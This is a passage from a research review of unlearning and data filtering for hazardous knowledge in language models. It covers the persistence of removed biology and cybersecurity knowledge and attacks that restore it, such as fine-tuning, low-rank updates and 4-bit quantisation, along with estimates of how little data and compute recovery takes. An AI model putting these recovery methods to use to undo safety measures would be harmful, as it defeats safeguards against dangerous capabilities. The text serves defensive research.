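If minor components are hard to restore, unlearning should last longer when it acts on them. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activity and several leading components from the vectors before computing the unlearning loss. The loss then acts mainly on the minor components that remain.

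They combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which turns MLP outputs at right angles to their original direction. In some runs they added Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that removes leading components from the weight updates themselves. Others used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they fine-tuned each model on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the rest. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning, with 25% expected from guessing:

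| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from CIR. That still fits the analysis, because CIR also steers unlearning away from the leading components. The last combination left very little biology knowledge to recover and preserved almost all general ability, scoring 64.5% on MMLU compared with 65.1% for the original model. But on cybersecurity, SAM protected better than MCU, although SAM isn't based on principal components.

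A control experiment supports the focus on leading components. When the team removed 32 random directions instead, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. Removing 32 lower-ranked components gave 36.9%.

These differences are based on few questions. The biology set has 144 questions and the cybersecurity set 203, so a fifth of each is about 29 and 41 questions. MCU's extra gain in biology amounts to roughly one question. The result also depended on how many components the team removed. Removing two raised biology accuracy after the attack to 36.7%, worse than not using MCU, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%.

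A stronger attack didn't change the ranking. This attack trains the unlearned models to reproduce the original model's internal activity on the facts available to the attacker. It fully restored held-out cybersecurity accuracy in the model unlearned with gradient difference, but the model unlearned with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU reached only 28.7%. A real attacker would have no use for this attack because it requires the original model, but the result makes it less likely that MCU only resists one kind of fine-tuning.

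### Retracing the erasure in a readable network

Kodama and colleagues used two-layer networks small enough to read off which weights hold a fact, which nobody can do in a language model. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "$x_6$ and $x_{15}$ and $x_{11}$ and $x_{10}$", and had to output yes if any clause was true. In the trained network, the first layer's weights show which variables each neuron combines, so a clause is visible as a group of large weights.

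The team then erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent and task-vector unlearning left the weights that encode the clause almost unchanged in direction. The other method trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the target clause, which makes it the closest counterpart here to a filtered model. This table gives the median number of epochs until the network again detected 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause, with a limit of 60:

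| Erasure method | Training on the erased clause | Training on all clauses | Training on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (in 46% of runs) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (in 83% of runs) |
| New network | 17 | Never | Never |

The new network relearned the clause about half as fast as the others did, and training on other clauses never brought it back. More surprisingly, training on all the clauses, including the erased one, didn't either. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network had organised its weights around the other clauses and couldn't easily fit in another. They also fine-tuned it at a fiftieth of the learning rate they had used to create it, which may have been too low for it to learn anything new.

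To find out how the clause returned from unrelated data, the team compared two changes in the weights linking each neuron to the clause's variables. One, $d_0$, runs from the erased network back to the original. The other, $d_f$, is the change that fine-tuning actually made. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

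For the erased clause, the average was between 0.98 and 1.00 after training on the other clauses. The clauses had four to eight variables, and a random direction would average about 0.42 with four variables and 0.29 with eight. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the weights almost directly back along the direction of the erasure, rather than recovering the clause by chance.

Symmetry alone can produce a high fraction, though. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so any two changes that treat them alike are parallel, even if one strengthens the clause and the other weakens it. When no two clauses shared a variable, clauses that had not been erased also scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Formulas with shared variables are better evidence because sharing breaks some of this symmetry. In those formulas, the erased clause still scored 0.98 after gradient ascent, but the others scored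 only about 0.8.

Recovery also depended only on how often the network correctly answered yes, so a network that had just become more likely to answer yes could count as recovered. That can't explain everything, because the new network could have recovered the same way but almost never did when it trained on the other clauses. These results favour a directed reversal over random drift, at least in small networks. They don't show how many directions the whole network needed, because the team measured each neuron and clause separately.

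### Recovery by rounding

Two years earlier, researchers had found a way to restore unlearned knowledge without any fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, simply rounded the weights of unlearned models. Quantisation, as engineers call this, stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory. With $N$ bits, it replaces a weight $w$ by

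$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. Across unlearning methods that included a retain term, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to 4 bits, they had 83%.

The effect was particularly strong for the text of the Harry Potter books. These scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real one, from 0 to 100:

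| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the books | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Then unlearned with NPO and a retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuned without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Simple rounding uses no data, so it can't have taught the models anything. The text must already have been in the unlearned weights. The model that never trained on the books gained nothing from rounding, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained no biology from fine-tuning on WikiText.

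Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training, so that the model keeps its other abilities. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, which makes the 4-bit step 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values stay distinct. In the experiments, 8-bit rounding restored almost nothing. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which changes smaller than half a step often vanish.

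This is probably not the whole explanation. A change of 0.02 pushes about one weight in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, but it is now concentrated in an arbitrary fifth of the weights. So rounding redistributes the unlearning changes more than it removes them. Perhaps unlearning depends on a precise pattern of small changes that this redistribution disrupts, while the original knowledge is robust enough to withstand it.

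Later methods change the model more, or change different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO, this lowered the score for the books after rounding from 66.0 to 0.0. But the method was very sensitive to its settings, and with gradient ascent it reduced the model's score on a test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to 0.0. *KUDA* (2026), a method that alters internal representations, kept most of its forgetting after rounding to 8 or 4 bits, but the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

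Recovery by rounding is therefore a weakness of particular unlearning methods, and developers can avoid it. For those methods, the recovery supports the distance account, since weights that unlearning barely changed round to nearly the same model as the original weights. It doesn't show that only a few directions matter, because rounding affects every weight in a matrix.

### Do filtered models need more directions?

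If fine-tuning has to build missing circuits in a filtered model, limiting it to a few directions should slow it more than it would in an unlearned model, where the circuits only need repair. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered and circuit-broken models both with and without this limit, but they published only the combined results, so their curves can't show the limit's effect. No one else seems to have published the direct comparison either.

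Averaging the runs could hide a real difference between kinds of fine-tuning. Commenters on the forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* discuss how TAR, the safeguard that trains a model against simulated attacks, protected against full fine-tuning but not against low-rank updates. One commenter expected that adding low-rank attacks to the simulation would fix this. The example shows that full fine-tuning isn't always the stronger attack, even though it can change the model more.

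There is fairly good evidence that a low-rank update is enough to undo suppression. *LUNE* (2025) unlearns entirely through low-rank updates and reports more successful forgetting than with full fine-tuning, so a low-rank repair exists for its method, as it does for circuit breaking. Xiao and colleagues also repeated their analysis with updates of rank 8 to 64 in place of full fine-tuning, and the leading components again changed most and recovered most. However, they did not report how much accuracy came back in these runs.

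There is less evidence on how well low-rank updates teach a model new material. *Behemoth* (2026) studied a small model trained on synthetic data, with weight matrices of rank 256. When full fine-tuning overwrote a single fact, fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change to a typical matrix. Rank-64 updates could overwrite facts by changing one block of the network, while rank-32 updates generally had to change several.

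Even one fact can thus involve many more directions than the single weight in the toy picture. But overwriting a fact is different from learning a subject. The model could already identify the question's topic and the kind of answer it required, so most of the circuit was probably in place. Full fine-tuning may also use more directions than it needs.

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so the missing test would take fairly little compute. One could fine-tune the filtered and circuit-broken models on the same biology papers, using updates of rank 1, 16 and 256 as well as full fine-tuning, and tune the learning rate for each. If the circuit-broken model recovered almost as fast at rank 1 as with full fine-tuning, while the filtered model recovered much more slowly at rank 1, that would favour the view that the circuit-broken model has a masked readout and the filtered model lacks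 the circuits. If low rank slowed both models by the same factor, the number of directions an update can change would explain little of the gap between them.

If low-rank fine-tuning quickly succeeded on the filtered model, that wouldn't prove the model already had most of the circuits, because even a rank-one update can store a lot. A rank-one update to every weight matrix in the layers of a model this size has about two million adjustable numbers, while the answers to all 1,273 four-option questions in WMDP-Bio amount to only about 2,500 bits. The test would therefore need to use facts that aren't in the fine-tuning data but that someone who understood the subject could work out.

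## What can a filtered model still build on?

A filtered model can still build on general skills such as reading, on its knowledge of related subjects, and on what little it learned about the missing subject from text the filter let through. Taken strictly, the missing-circuit explanation implies that such a model has nothing to reactivate. That seems roughly right for specialised facts, but not for most of the abilities needed to use them.

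### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models lacked only the facts or also the ability to use them. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in WMDP-Bio's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract added to the prompt.

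The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could find a fact in a passage and match it to a question. The circuit-broken models that had trained on the whole corpus did poorly on it, although fine-tuning on WikiText soon showed that they still had the facts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also stopped it from answering, even when the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, whereas filtering only removes the material it would have learned from.

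The test doesn't require much knowledge of biology, though. If a non-expert can easily answer a question from the abstract, a model can probably answer it by matching phrases. A filtered model might do much worse if it had to combine several papers or notice an error in one of them.

Anyone who has the papers needed to fine-tune a filtered model can also paste them into its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this person could read the papers themselves, so the model may not add much. None of their safeguards, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning when the relevant information was also in the prompt.

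Filtered models can also roughly distinguish the missing subject from other subjects. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. But the filtered models did poorly when the task was to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Their explanation is that the first task only requires a model to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, while the second requires some knowledge of medicine.

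### Neighbouring subjects help less than expected

A model that knows chemistry and medicine might pick up biology quickly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, where biology accounts for 3.7% of the tokens. Their weak filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

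On the neighbouring subjects, an unfiltered model would need 93% of the usual compute to reach the same loss as the weakly filtered model, and 33% to match the strictly filtered one. On biology, the figures for the two filters were almost the same, at 5% and 4%.

The team then fine-tuned both models on an equal mix of biology and other articles. The weakly filtered model reached the unfiltered model's biology loss after 85 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered model after 92 million. Removing most of the medicine and chemistry articles, along with any biology in them, therefore increased the fine-tuning needed by only about 8%.

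The corpus contains about 137 million tokens of biology, so the weakly filtered model caught up after training on the equivalent of 62% of what it had missed. The unfiltered model had trained on all of it. General skills and neighbouring subjects may have reduced the amount of biology the filtered model needed, but by less than half.

A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million tokens, so the effect of removing whole documents lasted six or seven times as long as the effect of unlearning. The ratio in Rathi and Radford's experiment was one and a half, perhaps partly because their models also had to learn the style of research papers. A model trained on Wikipedia has already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so its loss on biology articles should depend more on the biology.

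### Documents that slip through

Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when a filter misses some documents. They used children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish. A filter that misses 1% of the 718 million Spanish tokens leaves about 7 million. Even a few missed stories sharply lowered the model's loss on Spanish.

One study compared filtering with selective gradient masking, a method that reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish can change only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training. Text without a label can change any weight, but the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved part too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model's Spanish was almost as poor as a perfectly filtered model's.

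The difference was large even with many more labelling errors. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) went unlabelled, the finished model did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filter with the same error rate would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and retrained models on the data filtered with those labels. A small increase in the error rate weakened the filter much more when the rate was low than when it was already high. They also recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations on English web pages.

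By a rough calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' filter may have missed nearly 80,000 relevant documents. Their pretraining corpus had 410 million documents, and their most lenient filter removed 0.94% of them, or about 3.9 million. The estimate assumes that the removed documents were all relevant and that the word list caught 98% of all relevant documents, as it did in tests.

But the models probably learned less from those documents than one would expect from their number. Shilov and colleagues chose the missed stories at random, so the stories contained ordinary Spanish. A word list, by contrast, misses only documents with fewer than two of its specialist terms, and it is hard to explain much virology without those terms. This would explain how the filtered models could score near chance on the cloze questions despite so many missed documents. It also means that a word list filters out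 technical details better than facts that people state in plain language.

Shilov and colleagues worry that filtering errors will matter more as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training documents, in which the number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents work the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. So far, though, Rathi and Radford have found that filters become more effective as models grow, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model is still small, and they too suspect that much larger ones could learn from a handful of missed examples.

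### Words that a model reads but never predicts

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a model that read medical tokens without learning to predict them relearned medicine more than four times as fast as one that never read them. Both models had the same tokens excluded from the loss, so the difference must come from what the first model learned by reading them.

A training document might contain the sentence "The doctor treated his botulism with antitoxin, and he went home on Friday." With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "botulism" or "antitoxin", but it is still trained to predict "went home", and it can attend to the earlier tokens to do so. The gradient from that prediction then flows back through attention and adjusts how the model represents "botulism" and "antitoxin". Token removal replaces both words with placeholders, so the same gradient adjusts only the placeholder's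 representation.

The loss-masked model might therefore learn useful representations of medical words without a readout that produces those words, like the toy network with an intact feature and no readout. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that such representations form, but their relearning experiment doesn't test it.

Classifier errors could produce the same result. Suppose the classifier catches "botulism" but misses "antitoxin". Under loss masking, the model learns to predict "antitoxin" from a sentence that mentions botulism, so it learns that the two are connected. Under token removal, it learns to predict "antitoxin" after a placeholder that could stand for any medical word. A model trained with loss masking would then learn more from each missed token than one trained with token removal.

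To separate the two explanations, one could copy the input vectors for medical tokens from the loss-masked model into the other model, retrain it briefly on non-medical text so that the rest of the network adapts, and then measure how fast it relearns medicine. If it relearned much faster than a copy without the new vectors given the same retraining, the representations would be at least part of the cause. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since later layers may hold much of what the loss-masked model learned.

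Some indirect evidence supports the first explanation. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. If models learn to refuse by detecting unfamiliar tokens, as Rathi and Radford suggest, then medical words were less unfamiliar to the loss-masked model than to the token-removal model. But refusal rates are only a very indirect measure of a model's representations.

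### Viral proteins withheld and restored

Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some trained without viral proteins. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008. It raised the loss on viral proteins, and by more at each larger model size. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the viral loss by 0.161.

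The largest models also ranked the effects of mutations more accurately than the smallest, judged against laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, rank correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered models. So general knowledge of proteins gave the filtered models about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved equally.

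Training on the withheld proteins then closed the gap in loss at every model size. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining, and cost under $80 for the largest model. Rankings of mutations also recovered on average, though scores on a few individual tests stayed somewhat behind.

O'Brien and colleagues' language models, by contrast, were still behind after 10,000 steps. The two experiments differed in how much of the missing material the fine-tuning supplied. The protein models trained on the sequences that the filter had removed. The language models trained on 24,453 papers, whereas the stricter filter had removed about 35 million documents from the main phase of pretraining alone. The comparison isn't exact, because many of those documents were harmless and the papers included sources for the test questions. Still, part of the lasting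 gap may reflect missing background and not only slow learning.

A large gap could close quickly. Filtering did the most damage on a group of proteins from human-infecting viruses, mostly retroviruses, yet at 650 million parameters that group had caught up by the first check. Proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses needed at least seven times as much compute to catch up. Perhaps retroviral proteins are so similar that a model learns them well from plentiful data and a filtered model can pick them up from a few examples. Each example from a more varied group would teach the model less.

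Fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone also helped. Training the largest filtered model on measured effects of mutations in these proteins raised its rank correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two only shrank from about 0.12 to 0.09. The training seems to have taught both models how to predict the effects of mutations, and the filtered model could apply this to viruses without having learned their sequences.

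Knowledge of one viral family helped little with another. When a filter removed only some families, the damage was mostly limited to those families, and leaving retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data didn't make the other families harder to recover. All these results come from one pretraining run per model. Facts in text often imply one another, so knowledge may transfer between them more than it does between protein sequences.

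### How fast new facts go in

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) compares how quickly fine-tuning teaches a model facts it already knows and facts it doesn't. The researchers first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, could recall. They asked each question using ten different prompts, and collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

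They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts of both kinds. Part of the earlier difference existed before fine-tuning, since the model could already answer many of the known questions.

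A fairer way to compare the grades is to look at facts that the fine-tuning data left out. This table shows accuracy on such facts, grouped by how the model had answered before fine-tuning:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Top answer always right | Top answer sometimes right | Only samples right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, stopped at the peak | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
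| Unknown, stopped at the peak | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Unknown, 50 passes | 55.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 3.2% |

After fine-tuning on some facts, PaLM 2-S could recall a few that it had previously produced only in random samples, but almost none that it had never produced. Recall declined gradually between these two groups. The model's pretraining data wasn't filtered, so it may have included some of the "unknown" facts, which the model then learned too weakly to recall. Those facts may also concern obscure people and places, which could make them harder to learn for other reasons.

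The last row shows that learning unknown facts worsens recall of known ones. By the time the model had memorised all the unknown facts, it correctly recalled only 55.8% of the facts it had once known best. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models learn about new individuals. The models learned the new facts slowly, while their recall of individuals from pretraining dropped fast, and mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented the loss.

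It attributes the slow learning to overconfidence. As a model learns about some individuals, it also starts making confident wrong predictions about others it has never encountered, and fine-tuning has to correct these before the model can learn the new facts. The same might happen in a filtered model. It may know nothing about a virus but still answer confidently based on what it knows about other things, and a confident wrong answer takes longer to replace than a guess that treats all the options as equally likely.

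*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces a model's tendency to make things up. Someone fine-tuning a filtered model can use this method to protect what the model already knows, but it doesn't supply the facts that the filter removed.

A filtered model can therefore lack some parts of a subject more completely than others. Filtering works best on precise facts that appear only in specialist documents and can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus. The documents a filter misses seldom contain these facts, and training on one of them does little to bring out another. Filtering works much less well on knowledge that a model can infer, find in its prompt or pick up from passing mentions. After a little fine-tuning, a filtered model may be able to discuss a virus in general terms long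 before it can answer detailed questions about it.

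## Can suppression last longer than never having learned?

In small language models, filtering combined with suppression can last longer than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi left medical documents out of pretraining, as in ordinary filtering, but at regular intervals they also trained the models to predict those documents worse. Their largest model needed about twenty times as much fine-tuning as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. If the missing-circuit explanation were strictly true, suppression could last no longer than never having learned.

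### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of the corpus's tokens were gone. In tests, this cut caught 99% of medical pages, though fewer than half of the pages it removed were medical.

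They used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ is a multiplier, set to 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others. The plus sign makes the loss on medical text rise. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model badly, but here the ordinary steps repaired the model's other abilities before the next suppression step, so no retain term was needed. The method added about 2% to the pretraining compute.

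The team then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers, using whichever learning rate worked fastest, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. They call their method DETER. This table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
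|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The extra resistance did little harm to the model's other abilities. At the largest model size, DETER raised the loss on general text by 0.01 relative to the unfiltered model, while token filtering and RMU each raised it by 0.06. On biology questions, DETER raised the loss by 0.59, and the other two methods raised it by more than 1.

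Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model, which had little medical knowledge left to suppress. The RMU column therefore shows how much RMU adds to filtering, about 50% at the largest size, rather than how long RMU can suppress medical knowledge that a model has learned. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, where RMU did have to suppress learned medical knowledge, fine-tuning overcame it sooner than it overcame document filtering. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also seems to help only a little, since O'Brien and colleagues saw at most a slight improvement in resistance to fine-tuning.

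DETER also builds on filtering. A more direct test of suppression would leave the medical pages in the corpus, and Glarou and Jaggi tried this only at 113 million parameters. Suppression still created a gap that fine-tuning had to close, but it worked much better with filtering for the same increase in general loss. They suspect that filtering matters more at larger sizes, because a large model may have enough capacity to both learn medicine from the corpus and suppress it. Their main result therefore shows that a model can resist fine-tuning for longer than a filtered one, but not that suppressing learned medicine would be enough.

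The benefit depended on suppressing medicine during pretraining. When the team applied gradient ascent on the same pages to a finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, the model needed at most 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as before. With DETER, the figure was 13.5. One reason is that gradient ascent on a finished model couldn't suppress medicine as strongly without harming everything else. It left the loss on PubMed text about 0.5 above the unfiltered model's, whereas DETER left it 11.1 above.

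### What the twentyfold figure measures

The ratio is so large partly because the filtered model started close to the target loss. At the largest size, its loss on PubMed text started 0.21 above the target and reached it in two or three steps of 40,960 tokens each. The DETER model started 8.04 above the target and took about 51 steps.

In those few steps, the filtered models seem to have picked up the style of medical papers but no medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. In the three smaller filtered models, this loss was slightly higher after fine-tuning than before. At 521 million parameters, the loss went from 1.37 to 1.54 above the unfiltered model's.

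After 1.58 million tokens of fine-tuning, the loss on the questions for the DETER model of the same size had fallen from 5.33 to 2.32 above the unfiltered model's. But the token-filtered model started at 2.64, and had reached 2.34 when its PubMed loss caught up after 0.18 million tokens. So fine-tuning had brought the DETER model roughly to where a carefully filtered model starts. Most of that training probably undid the suppression, and the model still had to learn medicine. This would also explain why the two models' losses on the questions converged in a longer attack.

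On this reading, suppression works by pushing the model below ignorance, as in the toy example with two weights. Some of the team's smaller experiments support this. They trained models with 113 million parameters to imitate their own predictions from early in pretraining, before they could have learned much medicine. Relearning medicine then took about 1.4 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone, compared with nearly twice as much after gradient ascent at a similar general loss. Gradient ascent also did better than a version that stopped suppressing a token once its probability fell below that of a uniform guess.

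But depth can't be the whole explanation. The model with 521 million parameters started farther above its target than the largest one did, and still caught up sooner. An experiment with the optimiser shows this more clearly. In DETER, ordinary training and suppression each keep their own running averages of past gradients, which the optimiser uses to set its steps. When Glarou and Jaggi made them share one set of averages, a model with 224 million parameters ended pretraining with a PubMed loss 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 for separate averages. Nearly all the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model needed 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered one, compared with 3.4 times with separate averages.

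Sharing averages also raised the loss on biology abstracts by 54, while using separate averages raised it by 2. General loss was the same in both cases. A model can therefore seem to have far less medical knowledge, do much worse on a neighbouring subject, and still relearn medicine sooner.

### Larger models and later starts

The number of tokens needed to undo DETER grew about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the amount of pretraining text grew ninefold. The attack therefore needed fewer tokens relative to pretraining at the largest size (0.010%) than at the smallest (0.017%).

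Larger models also received more suppression steps. With one for every 50 ordinary steps, the smallest model took about 140 and the largest about 1,260. This may have contributed to the trend, although more suppression steps don't always increase resistance. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge every 20 steps with a smaller multiplier, in a model with 113 million parameters, resistance fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.8 times that of filtering.

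They also varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave more resistance than starting at the beginning, at every model size they tested. At 521 million parameters, the late start needed 16.0 times as much fine-tuning as filtering did, compared with 13.5 times for the early start. But the late start also damaged biology more, raising the loss on biology questions 1.02 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.70 for the early start. The team suggests that gradient ascent can target medicine only after the model represents it separately from other subjects, and that larger models may reach this point earlier.

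A late start may also help because more of the suppression comes just before the attack. In every run, suppression of medicine continued until the end of pretraining. Stopping it halfway through would show whether the effect survives a long period of ordinary training, which matters because developers usually train a model further before releasing it.

The protection is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER in the largest model amount to about 335 papers of the average length in WMDP-Bio's forget set, and training a model of this size for 51 steps takes only minutes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, so finding good text may be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, but collecting 335 papers would be much easier. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's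 loss. The results come from a single pretraining run per setting, and nobody has tried the method on a model with more than 1.03 billion parameters.

### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing gain over filtering alone when they trained their filtered models on false biology. In one version, Claude replaced the names, numbers and technical terms in advanced passages so that the text would still look plausible to a non-expert. In the other, it replaced the material on biological threats with high-school facts about cells until the text was close to nonsense. Models trained on these documents seemed to relearn slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but showed no benefit on the other tests.

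The rewriting method may be the problem, since an earlier proof of concept by Anthropic's alignment team had worked. Claude rewrote each passage separately, without keeping the false claims consistent. Suppose that Sony owns Beats Music in one document, Nintendo owns it in another, and Samsung owns it in a third. A model trained on all three learns that Beats Music has a large corporate owner, but it doesn't learn a firm wrong answer that fine-tuning would have to replace. The right answer may even be easier for it to learn, because it has already learned that the owner is a large company.

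Training on false documents still rewards a model for predicting biological prose, so the model can build representations of the subject even when the facts are wrong. DETER uses gradient ascent, which penalises the model for predicting such prose at all. The false documents also appeared only in the last phase of pretraining, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason they failed, since DETER worked well with a late start. A direct comparison would have to use both methods on the same model, because the two experiments differed in size, subject and test.

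### Slowing recovery in finished models

Many developers want to remove knowledge from a model that they have already trained. LOCUS, a method that Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, designed for this purpose, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. It swaps internal activity between the two questions to find the parts of the network that most affect the hazardous answers. Within those parts, it looks for directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, sets aside whatever overlaps with ordinary text, and removes the rest from the weights:

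$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, QQ^{\top})$$

The columns of $Q$ are the directions, and $\lambda$ sets how much of them to remove. LOCUS then runs 100 steps of further unlearning on a small share of the weights, leaving out the part of each gradient that would affect retained abilities.

Das and Roy attacked the unlearned models with a rank-8 update trained on 100 held-out biology questions. For Qwen3-8B, an open model that originally scored 64.8% on WMDP-Bio, accuracy returned as follows:

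| Fine-tuning steps | After gradient ascent | After LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

LOCUS slowed recovery considerably, but after 100 steps the model had regained about three quarters of its lost accuracy and was still improving. Das and Roy call this "delayed rather than prevented recovery". The model recovered this much even though a linear probe's accuracy on its middle layers had fallen to about 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

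Some of the recovery may not come from knowledge of biology, since a model could rise from 37.8% to the mid-forties just by learning to choose the longest answer. Running the same attack on a filtered model would show how much accuracy a model can gain without having known the material, but Das and Roy didn't do this. They mention full retraining only to compare running times, giving 18.5 hours on one chip for Qwen3-8B. That can't be pretraining from scratch, which would take a single chip years.

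Tran and Woo did include networks that had never learned the forgotten data. Their method tries to maximise the relearning delay, the measure for which they derived a bound. At each step it computes

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}} - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

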